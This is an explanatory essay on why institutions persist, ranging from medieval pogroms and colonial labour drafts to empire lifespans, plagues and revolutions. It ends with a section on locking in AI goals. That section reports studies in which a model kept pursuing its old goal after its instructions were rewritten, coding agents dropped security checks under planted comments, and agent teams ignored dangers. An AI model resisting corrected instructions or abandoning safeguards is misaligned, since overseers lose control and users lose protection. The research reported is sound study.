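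"Persecution Perpetuated" uses six measures of antisemitism in Germany in the 1920s and 1930s, including votes, deportations and letters to a Nazi newspaper. Towns with a medieval pogrom gave the Nazi Party about 1.4 percentage points more of the vote in 1928 than towns without one, after controlling for population and religion. In November 1938, attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94 per cent of the towns with a medieval pogrom, compared with 79 per cent of the others.

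Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, argue that the voting result depends on a few unusual towns. In sixteen towns, fourteen of them in Bavaria, the Nazi vote was far from what the regression predicted. When they estimated the effect on the median town, which extreme cases hardly influence, it fell to 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

They also ran the same regression on parties that antisemites had little reason to support. A medieval pogrom predicted about 1.1 points more for the liberal DDP in 1924, although many Jews backed that party. This result also weakens in a median regression, but the result for the two liberal parties combined gets stronger. If pogroms predict both liberal and Nazi votes, they may be measuring something other than hatred of Jews.

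Guinnane and Hoffman suggest that the pogroms of 1349 indicate where government was divided. Medieval rulers often protected Jews in return for taxes. In Regensburg, the mayor, council and leading citizens united to maintain that protection in 1349, and the Jewish community survived. In Nuremberg, the emperor and the city council shared power over the Jews, and a new, indebted council allowed the pogrom with the emperor's permission. Finley and Koyama, in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, find that persecution was generally more intense where authority was more fragmented. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, add that the severity of the plague and the economic ties between Jews and their neighbours mattered.

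By coincidence, Bavaria had both fragmented authority in the 1340s and the best Nazi organisation in 1928. The party started there, and Hitler could speak there while Prussia banned him from doing so. But by Guinnane and Hoffman's own figures, Bavarian towns were no more likely to have had a pogrom than towns elsewhere, so the party's strength in Bavaria as a whole can't explain the correlation. The correlation would have to come from differences within Bavaria, and Guinnane and Hoffman do point to Franconia, a region where authority was especially divided and the party especially active.

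Voigtländer and Voth, in *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, accuse their critics of "reverse p-hacking", or trying different methods until the significance goes away. They re-ran their analysis without Bavaria and called the results nearly identical. That is true of the synagogue attacks, deportations and letters, where the estimates rose slightly, but not of the Nazi vote in 1928, where the effect halved to 0.7 points. The estimates for that vote are uncertain enough that the fall could be due to chance.

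Guinnane and Hoffman reply that the government and the Nazi Party organised the 1938 attacks on synagogues, so the attacks are a poor measure of what local people felt.

Joseph Francis then used large language models to recode the historical sources. He argued that the findings were fragile and depended on doubtful decisions about which towns had had pogroms. Guinnane and Hoffman had already disputed the coding in the 2024 appendix to their paper. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply in *Persistence Perpetuated* that Francis changed roughly 8 per cent of the codings and made many linguistic and historical mistakes. They report that most of the individual results and a combined measure of antisemitism remain significant even with his data, and that comparisons between nearby towns with and without pogroms hardly change.

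Their best evidence is the comparison of nearby towns, because towns close together share most of the regional characteristics that worry Conley and Kelly. But if hatred of Jews was part of local culture, it should have spread between neighbouring towns as people traded and married, and Guinnane and Hoffman doubt that such sharp differences could have lasted.

So there is probably a correlation between medieval pogroms and later antisemitism that doesn't depend on Bavaria or on a few coding decisions. It is much less certain that families and neighbours passed down the hatred for six centuries. Voigtländer and Voth also found less persistence in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. That would be useful evidence about what ends old attitudes, but Sevilla considers their sample too small to support the comparison.

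### Which designs can measure durability

A natural experiment doesn't solve the problem of neighbouring places. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, applied simple geographical checks to 25 studies and found that effects typically fell by more than half. Studies with a credible strategy for identifying causes did no better than plain correlations. Dell's boundary, for instance, is a good way to find similar households to compare, but Spain drew only one, so any other difference across it could be mistaken for an effect of the labour draft.

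The close referendums that Freitas-Groff studied are much stronger evidence than the colonial cases. Chance decided hundreds of votes separately, in different states and years, so one regional accident can't account for the overall pattern. Colonial history has no comparable set of separate chance outcomes. Studies that follow the same places over time are also more reliable than those that compare places at one date. Kelly found that correcting for geography made estimates from studies over time more precise, but made estimates from single-date comparisons much less precise.

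Another good design compares the children of immigrants. They live in the same country, under the same laws, but their parents came from places with different histories. If the children differ, the cause must be something that families pass on, rather than local courts or roads. This design works for attitudes such as trust, but it can't test whether colonial property law persisted, because the immigrants left that law behind.

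Voth makes a related distinction between studies that measure the same trait in the past and the present and studies that link a past trait to a different present one, such as slave exports to income. Studies of a single trait, such as the religion of German counties, give researchers fewer combinations of variables to search for a significant result. They also make it easier to say what has lasted.

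Even a reliable colonial study usually couldn't give a half-life, because it measures the gap between places only once. Households inside the boundary of Peru's labour draft consume about 25 per cent less today, but nobody knows how large the gap was when the draft ended in 1812. If the gap was 50 per cent then, its half-life is about 190 years. If it was 25 per cent, it hasn't shrunk, and if it was smaller, it has grown, as the gap in Indian wheat yields did. Sevilla considers it an open question whether such effects usually fade, hold steady or increase.

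He roughly estimates their size by averaging the natural experiments in the seven studies he reviewed. He suggests that a difference of one standard deviation in the historical cause leads to a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations in the modern outcome, which accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between places. Plain correlations average 0.28, or about 8 per cent of the variation. Both percentages are far below the three-quarters that Acemoglu and colleagues attributed to institutions, although their figure covers everything that shapes a country's institutions, not a single event.

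An institution's effects can also outlast the goal it was meant to serve. Spain set up the labour draft to get silver, and Britain set land rules in India to collect revenue. Both empires lost that income when they lost the territory. If these studies are right, people in the affected districts are still poorer because of decisions made in Madrid and Calcutta, even though nobody is still pursuing the goals behind those decisions.

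## Wars, revolutions, plagues and collapses

Like Spain's and Britain's, most empires have ended within a few centuries, and researchers disagree about whether they become more fragile with age.

### How long empires and states have lasted

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600, and found that their risk of ending was about the same at every age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger list covering five thousand years. But *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off.

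| Study | Cases | Type of case | Yearly risk of ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbesman | 41 | Ancient empires | Constant, about 0.45% |
| Ciliberti | 168 | Empires of all periods | Constant, about 0.34% |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 | Premodern states | Rises for 200 years, then levels off |

The two constant risks correspond to half-lives of about 150 and 210 years, so a typical empire has lasted roughly ten times as long as a typical constitution.

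Arbesman's sample was probably too small to detect ageing, meaning a risk of ending that rises with age. At a constant risk of 0.45 per cent a year, about 8 of 41 empires would end in their first fifty years. If the risk in those years were half as high, about 4 would, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Among 324 states, the same two risks would give about 66 and 35 endings, a difference that chance is much less likely to produce. Small sample size is a weaker explanation for Ciliberti's result, because his sample is larger.

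The lists also count different things. Scheffer and colleagues used data in which a state can end through a change of dynasty as well as a full collapse (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). Ciliberti also counts each Chinese dynasty separately, but he treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire. Kemp left out thirty polities because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. Two of them, Elam and Venice, are among the longest-lived in Ciliberti's list. Leaving out long-lived states makes old states look more fragile than they were, and short-lived states leave fewer records, which makes young states look safer. Either error could make a constant risk of ending appear to rise with age.

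If the rise in risk is real, it is more informative than a fall would be, because it means that individual states became more vulnerable. A mixture of fragile and robust states, each with a constant risk, could produce a fall but not a rise.

Tim Kohler argues that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition (*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023)). For example, the Pueblo farming societies of the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Ciliberti, by contrast, finds that empires tend to collapse while they are still close to their average size, and infers that the likely cause is something rare and external, such as a massive invasion. But territory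 is a poor measure of an empire's health, since an empire can keep all its provinces while its treasury empties.

### War and occupation

French armies controlled the German Rhineland by 1795, and France annexed it in 1802. The occupiers abolished landlords' feudal rights and the guilds, which had decided who could practise a trade. They also brought in a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. Napoleon later imposed similar reforms on satellite states in north-western Germany, partly to weaken the local elites who might have resisted him.

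After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the fate of the French reforms in Germany depended on who took over. Most of the Rhineland went to Prussia, which was carrying out its own reforms, and a new local elite that had gained from the French codes fought successfully to keep them. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) reports that in Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the changes.

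They also estimate that nineteen years of French rule raised the share of people living in towns by about 12 percentage points by 1900. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only thirteen territories and is not statistically significant for 1900 alone. The effects for 1850, 1875 and 1900 are jointly significant at around the 5 per cent level, but only when larger territories are given more weight.

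Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that many of the reform dates used by Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues are wrong. They date Brunswick's final abolition of its guilds to 1821, for example, rather than 1864. The dates matter because both groups measure reform by the average number of years each change had been in force. By 1850, the original dates give 32 years in the occupied territories and 16 in the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe, while Kopsidis and Bromley's dates give 33 and 28.5. They think coal explains German industrialisation better than the reforms do.

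They weaken their case by exaggerating how brief the occupation was. They write that only 5 per cent of Germans lived under it for more than six years, but the share works out to about 14 per cent from the population figures in their own table.

*Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (Edwards 2021) raises the more serious problem that most of the Prussian counties France reformed were in the west, which already had more rural industry and weaker landlords than the east. Once Edwards accounts for such regional differences, he finds no benefit from French rule. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (Donges, Meier and Silva 2023) found more than twice as many patents per person in the counties that France occupied longest as in unoccupied ones, but older regional differences could affect that comparison too. So there is good evidence that an occupation can permanently end a legal order,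 but much weaker evidence that the French occupation made people richer.

Prussia also shows that a defeated government may dismantle its own institutions. Its officials had debated for decades whether to end serfdom, and they abolished it in 1807, the year after Napoleon beat their army.

Under the American occupation of Japan after 1945, landlords could keep only a limited amount of land, and the government bought the rest and sold it cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. The share of farmland owned by the people who worked it rose from 51 to 89 per cent between 1947 and 1949, according to *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025).

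The American advisers hoped that tenants who owned land would reject communism. Chiang and colleagues find that where the share of households receiving land was one standard deviation higher, right-wing parties won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote in 1955 and the Socialists about 1.5 points less. The researchers' evidence from a similar reform in Taiwan suggests that the new owners wanted stability. They were probably not voting out of gratitude, since a Socialist had been prime minister during part of the reform. The sons of Japanese beneficiaries also leaned right.

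Outsiders could carry out land reform because they had no obligations to the landlords. In Taiwan, the ruling party had just fled mainland China and had few ties to local landowners. In the Philippines, landowners had close ties to politicians and used those ties to weaken both the land laws and their enforcement.

Many officials of the Nazi regime held government posts in West Germany after the occupation. In 1957 about 77 per cent of the justice ministry's senior officials were former members of the Nazi Party, according to *Die Akte Rosenburg* (2016), a history commissioned by the ministry. They now worked for a democracy, and the Nazi regime never returned.

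Japan and West Germany are unusual successes of foreign-imposed democracy. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which foreigners replaced a government. They found that holding elections and reforming institutions did little to produce democracy unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous, or had been a democracy before. Foreign armies have often managed to remove a political order, but they have had much less control over what replaced it.

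### Plague and serfdom

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. It left the land and most of the tools intact, so the survivors' labour became more valuable.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose land and labour matter equally, so that

output = √(land × workers)

If 40 per cent of the workers die, a worker's contribution to output rises by a factor of 1/√0.6, or about 29 per cent, and the value of an acre falls by about 23 per cent. Landlords could then compete for workers with higher wages and lower rents, or use force to keep workers on the old terms.

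English landlords first tried force, with a law in 1351 that fixed wages at their pre-plague level and let officials punish workers who asked for more. But each landlord did better by quietly paying above the limit than by leaving fields unploughed, and serfs who ran away could easily find someone to take them in. Rebels demanded an end to serfdom in 1381, and the king's men crushed them. Serfdom faded anyway over the next century, as tenants left and landlords offered easier terms to replace them. Real wages roughly doubled, although most of the rise came after grain prices fell in the 1370s.

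East of the Elbe, landlords gained more power over peasants. A Polish law of 1496 allowed only one peasant a year to leave each village, and another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week. Russia's law code of 1649 let landlords reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled.

The economist Evsey Domar pointed out in 1970 that scarce labour gives landlords a stronger motive to bind workers to the land, so scarcity alone can't explain why workers became free. The historian Robert Brenner argued that the outcome depended on the relative power of peasants and landlords. Western peasants had strong village communities that had defended their rights for generations, while eastern villages were newer and less organised. Eastern princes also depended on their nobles and gave them courts and police powers, which made it much harder for one landlord to shelter another's serfs.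 Later, western cities' demand for grain made forced labour in the east more profitable.

The contrast between east and west is less clear evidence of the plague's effects than it looks. In a 2022 study, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to track farming across Europe. They found no sign of a collapse in parts of Poland, so the plague may have killed far fewer people there. The eastern laws also came one to three centuries after the plague. The plague can explain why labour became scarce in England, but serfdom in the east probably owed a good deal to later events. Serfdom lasted in Prussia until the reforms of 1807, and landlords there kept some of their powers until about 1850.

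### Revolution and levelling

Russia's revolution of February 1917 began with strikes and bread protests in Petrograd, then the capital, while the First World War was going badly for Russia. On 26 February, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers shot into the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning part of the Volynsky Regiment refused to go out against the crowds again, and its men went to other barracks to persuade the soldiers there to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had done so. Within days the generals advised the tsar to abdicate, and he did. The Bolsheviks seized power that autumn, took the landlords' estates without compensation, and built their own army and secret police.

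The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that nearly every large reduction in economic inequality followed one of four violent shocks: wars that mobilised whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. In Japan, one of his most striking cases, the richest 1 per cent's share of reported income fell from 19.9 per cent in 1938 to 6.4 per cent in 1945, before the Americans had redistributed any land. Wartime controls on rents, dividends and pay had cut the incomes of the rich, and bombing and inflation had destroyed much of their wealth.

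Scheidel has assembled much evidence that such shocks can level incomes. His stronger claim, that little else ever has, is more doubtful. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet the income share of its richest 1 per cent fell from over 20 per cent early in the twentieth century to about 4 per cent around 1980. Scheidel replies that Sweden also mobilised and raised taxes because it feared invasion, but much of the fall came long after 1945, under governments that unions and voters had put in place. Inequality also fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s without a major war, though Scheidel considers that fall modest and possibly temporary.

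Similar shocks have also had different effects. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that wealth inequality in northern Italy fell after the Black Death but not after the plague of 1630, which killed about a third of the population there. One of his explanations is that the Black Death had broken up estates, because many heirs died or inherited at once, and rich families responded by adopting legal arrangements that kept property together. An elite that survives one shock may therefore be better prepared for the next.

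### Collapse and rebuilding

Around 1200 BC, fires destroyed the palaces that had governed much of Greece. Palace clerks had kept accounts of grain, wool and workers in a script now called Linear B. The script disappeared with the palaces, and Greeks seem to have had no writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. The old word for a king mostly dropped out of political use, and the later word, *basileus*, came from the title of a minor local official. Historians still disagree about whether invaders, drought, earthquakes or rebels did most of the damage.

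China's institutions recovered from a similarly long breakdown. The Han dynasty fell in AD 220, and rival states divided the country for most of the next 370 years. The Sui dynasty, which reunited it in 589, restored a central bureaucracy, a common law code and a national register of households. It also held the first imperial examinations.

Linear B was used only for palace records, and perhaps a few dozen clerks at each palace knew it. Once the palaces had burned, nobody had a reason to teach it. In China, families across the country owned and studied the classics, and each rival court kept officials who could write, tax and judge cases. Even northern rulers from nomadic families employed such officials. An institution is easier to rebuild if many people have the knowledge it requires and whoever wins has a use for them.

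### Families that outlasted the old order

China's Communist government tried harder than almost any other to destroy an elite. Its land reform, mostly complete by 1952, seized about 43 per cent of the country's farmland, and officials and villagers killed perhaps a million or more landlords. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, the government closed universities for years and discriminated against descendants of landlords.

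*Persistence Through Revolutions* (Alberto Alesina and colleagues, 2020) found that these policies largely erased the elite's advantages in the next generation, but that the advantages returned in the one after. People whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn about 16 per cent more than others and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling. They are also more likely to believe that hard work leads to success. Since the families had lost their land, the researchers think they passed on values and skills, and that ties between relatives also helped.

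Slaveholding families in the American South recovered even faster. Enslaved people accounted for nearly half of all wealth in the South in 1860, and emancipation wiped out that wealth without compensation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white households that were equally rich before the Civil War but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those that had held more in slaves were much poorer than the others by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. Marriage into other elite families seems to have helped more than inherited skills.

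This comparison isolates the effect of losing slave wealth well, but it can't show how far the planters as a class kept their position, because both groups of households were rich and white. The planters kept most of their land, and by 1877 their political allies had regained control of every southern state government.

In both countries, elite families outlasted the system that had made them rich. The descendants of Chinese landlords do not collect rents as their grandfathers did, and legal slavery never returned to the South, although southern states soon found other ways to subordinate Black workers. A reset can therefore permanently end a set of rules and still leave many of the same families near the top.

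### Where the shocks came from

Foreign armies ended the guilds of the Rhineland and the power of Japan's landlords, and neither change required the old regime's officials to rebel. The occupation of Japan depended on Japanese officials' obedience, since they carried out the land reform under American orders. The plague also came from outside, but serfdom in England ended because serfs left and employers ignored the law capping wages. If every landlord had returned runaways, serfdom might have survived the plague.

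Refusal to obey decided the outcome more directly in Petrograd, where the tsar had plenty of soldiers but could no longer make them shoot. It also mattered in the American South, where around half a million enslaved people fled to the Union army's lines during the Civil War. Their flight deprived the Confederacy of labour and gave the Union many of its soldiers, though emancipation still depended on the Union winning.

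There is no complete count of how many orders ended in each way. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives a rough guide by simulating the Old World's agrarian states. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from within after their elites outgrew the positions available, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If nothing else changed, removing all internal collapses would lengthen the average state's life by only about 43 per cent.

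Unlike the others, the largest empires in the simulation had few rivals strong enough to invade them, and all of them fell from within. If real states behave similarly, soldiers and officials who could never refuse an order would help a ruler only modestly in a world of competing powers, but would remove one of the few remaining threats to a ruler with no serious rivals.

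## Reinterpretation of texts and exact copying of AI goals

Soldiers and officials who never refuse an order will still fail a ruler if they come to understand his orders differently from how he meant them. A founder's programme lasts only if people copy its text without errors, readers keep giving its words the same meaning, and those who act on it stay committed to it. Computers have almost completely solved copying. But readers can still apply an exactly copied text in ways its authors would have rejected, even without a constitutional amendment or an open dispute like the one over Zhu Xi's readings.

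### One clause and two rulings

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to one, an 1890 Louisiana law that required railways to carry black and white passengers in separate carriages. The majority held that separating the races did not in itself mark black people as inferior. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court applied the same clause, its wording unchanged, and held unanimously that separate public schools were "inherently unequal".

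The Court had already weakened *Plessy* before 1954. In 1950 it ruled that a new law school for black students in Texas was not equal to the University of Texas's, partly because it lacked the older school's reputation and influential graduates. The ruling did not overturn *Plessy*, but it made its test much harder for a segregated school to pass.

The justices in *Brown* also tried to recover the original meaning. They had the lawyers reargue the case on what Congress and the states had intended in 1868, but found the evidence inconclusive 86 years later. Congress had allowed segregated schools in Washington at the time, and much of the South had hardly any public schools. The legal scholar Michael McConnell later argued that the original understanding did support *Brown*, because most Republicans in Congress voted in the 1870s to ban segregated schools. Many other scholars disagree.

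### Catholic teaching on usury

In the Gospel of Luke, Jesus tells his followers to lend without expecting anything back. The medieval Church treated any charge for a loan as the sin of usury, and the Council of Vienne (1311–12) declared that anyone who stubbornly denied this should be punished as a heretic.

Theologians nevertheless let lenders recover certain costs. Thomas Aquinas accepted compensation for a loss that the loan caused, but not for profit the lender might have made elsewhere. Many later theologians accepted both. Suppose a merchant could earn 8 florins by investing 100, but lends the money to a neighbour instead. Aquinas would let him ask for only 100 back, while the later theologians would allow 108. The exception for forgone profit mattered little when few lenders had anywhere else to invest, but as markets grew, it came to cover most ordinary loans.

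Pope Benedict XIV restated the ban on charging interest in 1745 and kept the exceptions. In the 1830s Roman officials told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate, and the Church's 1917 code of canon law allowed interest at that rate. Catholics now mostly use the word "usury" for exorbitant rates.

Defenders of the Church argue that its principle on usury stayed the same while the economy changed. Critics think the Church abandoned the ban in all but name. The history fits both accounts fairly well, so anyone trying to detect drift would have difficulty telling whether people were applying an old rule to new facts or had adopted a new rule under the old name.

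### How error correction works

Digital error correction protects stored data against accidental damage. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of each bit (a 0 or a 1) and uses the value that most copies share.

Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped:

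3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about 1 in 330,000. If the computer restores any damaged copy to the majority value, the next year starts with three good copies again.

| Copies | Chance the bit is wrong after one year | Chance it is wrong after 1,000 years, with yearly repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 43% (repair is impossible) |
| 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 0.3% |
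| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The repairs are essential because, if nobody checked the three copies until the thousandth year, the majority would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single copy.

A trillion-bit file kept in fifteen copies and repaired yearly would have a better than 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years without one wrong bit. Real storage is much more reliable than in this example, and modern error-correcting codes need far less duplication. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that the number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

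All of this assumes that errors are independent. If a faulty update writes the same mistake to every copy, a majority vote among the copies won't correct it. If such a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each year, it will probably occur within a million years, and adding copies won't help. Storing copies in distant places protects against earthquakes and meteors, but not against a mistake sent to all of them.

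### Storing the interpreter as well as the text

Error correction could preserve the words "equal protection" perfectly, but their meaning would still be as open to interpretation as it was in 1896. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing a mind that can interpret the text, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start up the stored mind and ask it to judge.

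The mind would start from its original state each time, so nothing it had learned in earlier cases could have changed its values. But someone would have to explain the current case to it, and how they explained it might influence the answer. The proposed remedy is to start many copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and have them compare their conclusions. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others.

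Constant resets would make most other work impossible, because the AI would keep losing what it had learned. For jobs that need long experience, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervision by copies that know less. For example, a research AI might spend years on a problem while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they would be less exposed to whatever might have changed the researcher's goals, and they could block anything catastrophic.

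The supervisors could either judge for themselves whether the researcher still shared the institution's values, or check only that it was trying to do what the central interpreter would want. The paper leans towards the second approach for complicated goals. An AI trying to follow the interpreter could ask it when in doubt, whereas AIs that each held their own version of the values might slowly diverge and come into conflict. But a corrupted interpreter would mislead everyone, so the institution might need several interpreters.

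### MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution

MacAskill combines these ideas in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He imagines that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes.
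3. Store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in many places.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that the systems enforcing the constitution have kept their goals as they learned.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

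Anyone who reloaded the founders to interpret the Constitution would also have to choose which founder to ask, and at what age. Madison and Hamilton wrote most of the *Federalist Papers* in 1787 and 1788, but by 1791 Hamilton thought the Constitution let Congress charter a national bank and Madison thought it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law chartering a second bank because he thought a generation of practice had settled the question.

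The designers of an AI constitution could avoid open disagreement about its meaning by saving a copy of a single AI to interpret it. The copy would give a definite answer to every question, but its answers would depend on when the designers saved it and how its training had gone. If they saved it a year too early, that mistake would last as long as the constitution did.

### Briefing a judge from the past

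Suppose the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment had stored a digital judge in 1868 and the Supreme Court had reloaded it for *Brown*. The judge would have to learn what had happened since. One accurate briefing might start with the segregated schools that Congress had allowed in Washington, and another with how important schooling had become and how southern states had used segregation to keep black citizens down. If copies with different briefings reached different verdicts, the Court would know that the answer depended on the briefing, but it would still have to choose. Finnveden and colleagues think comparing copies could remove a lot of the arbitrariness, but they accept that it might not remove all of it.

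They would also suspect drift if a less-informed copy read a short, accurate summary of its successor's goals and was confident that the successor had broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Many legislators of 1868 would have reacted that way to learning that states could no longer segregate schools by race, so the check might have blocked *Brown*. A medieval theologian could also have reacted differently to two accurate summaries of the Church's later position on interest. He would have been horrified to hear that the Church let ordinary savers collect it, but perhaps not to hear that the Church let lenders recover what they had given up by lending.

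The paper acknowledges that these methods would suppress changes that come from moral reflection as well as unwanted changes. An institution could exempt changes made through approved kinds of reflection, but it would still have to decide which changes counted as reflection.

New facts can also undermine the concepts used to state a goal. Suppose a stored judge must uphold the rule of one person, one vote, and a digital citizen makes a thousand copies of herself just before an election. The judge learned the word "person" in a world where nobody could do this, so it could allow one vote or a thousand without any error in its memory. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a broader worry that includes this case. Correctly processing new information might change an AI's goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be.

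A majority vote among copies of an AI protects its goals only against random changes. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10 per cent chance of such a change, a majority would be affected only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But copies of the same AI are likely to find the same bad argument convincing. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an argument persuades all of them, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many copies take part.

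### The fallback of halting inquiry

If an argument kept leading AI copies astray or dividing them, a cautious institution could stop its systems from considering that argument. If it still had to make a decision that involved the argument, it could choose an option that was certainly not disastrous, even if it was not the best one. It could also halt all philosophy that might change its values. In the extreme case, it would stop technological and social change as well, to prevent any case its founders had not considered.

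Finnveden and colleagues think it "more likely than not" that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate internal drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so while completely stagnant. Remaining stable for a trillion years would require space travel. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that this is feasible, and that it is more likely than not if no alien civilisation interferes.

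Much of this confidence comes from the fallback of stopping research, which only some institutions could use. A world government could perhaps do so, but a country with rivals would fall behind them, much as Qing China fell behind the powers that defeated it. A society that stagnated too early might also still be on Earth when the planet became uninhabitable. The case for permanent stability is considerably weaker for an institution that wants to keep learning.

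### Goal drift in language-model agents

Experiments provide some evidence about how well current AI agents keep to their goals in use. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails from simulated colleagues that encouraged the opposite aim but contained no order to change.

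All four models drifted from their goals. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift), models assigned to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions only stated the goal. More emphatic instructions reduced drift substantially in every case. With such instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words.

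Newer models did better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over thirty simulated quarters in any model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest they tried. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for thirty quarters and had the newer models continue from its record. Several continued to drift, and some others identified the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the fund experiments.

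The drift in these experiments happened within a single long task and did not alter the models' weights, so starting a fresh copy would have removed it. But a fresh copy that reads its predecessor's records can pick up the drift from them. An institution that relies on resets would therefore need records that no drifted system wrote.

Summaries can introduce errors even if every system remains faithful. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly condenses its notes can gradually change their content, such as how strongly someone prefers something. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a test in which agents averaged well under 40 per cent at keeping their memories up to date. A stored judge that relied on such notes would be poorly informed.

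Agents also drift more readily towards some values than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another, and planted comments in the code that argued for the other side. When told to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini complied in every run at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it disobeyed in every run. The agents mostly resisted the opposite pressure, to give up security for speed or convenience. An exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which drifted away from protecting users' privacy.

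Values instilled in training can override later instructions. This is encouraging for a founder who puts the right values into the training, but it could be an obstacle for a successor who wants to change course through new instructions. When Menon and colleagues rewrote models' instructions halfway through a run to reverse their goal, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

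These tests last only dozens of steps, while the claims cover millions of years, and companies have since released stronger models. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 suggests that the kind of drift Arike and colleagues measured may be fairly easy to fix, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that keeps updating its weights over decades of learning.

### Teams of identical agents

An institution of faithful agents may still act differently from any one of them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. They therefore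 had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

A single agent running Claude Mythos Preview wrote programs that caught about 59 percentage points more cases than those written by a team of nine agents running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and only 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the job and ignored or explained away dangers they would have dealt with if working alone.

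Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective approach combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority to change anyone's code to meet it. This fits Finnveden and colleagues' preference for a central interpreter. It also suggests that mutual supervision could fail even if every supervisor were an exact copy with the right values. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which checking agents commonly reject work that already meets the goal.

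### Training successors

Copying a finished model preserves it exactly, but AI companies regularly replace their models with new ones, which acquire their values through training. A company can give two generations of models the same statement of values and still get different behaviour.

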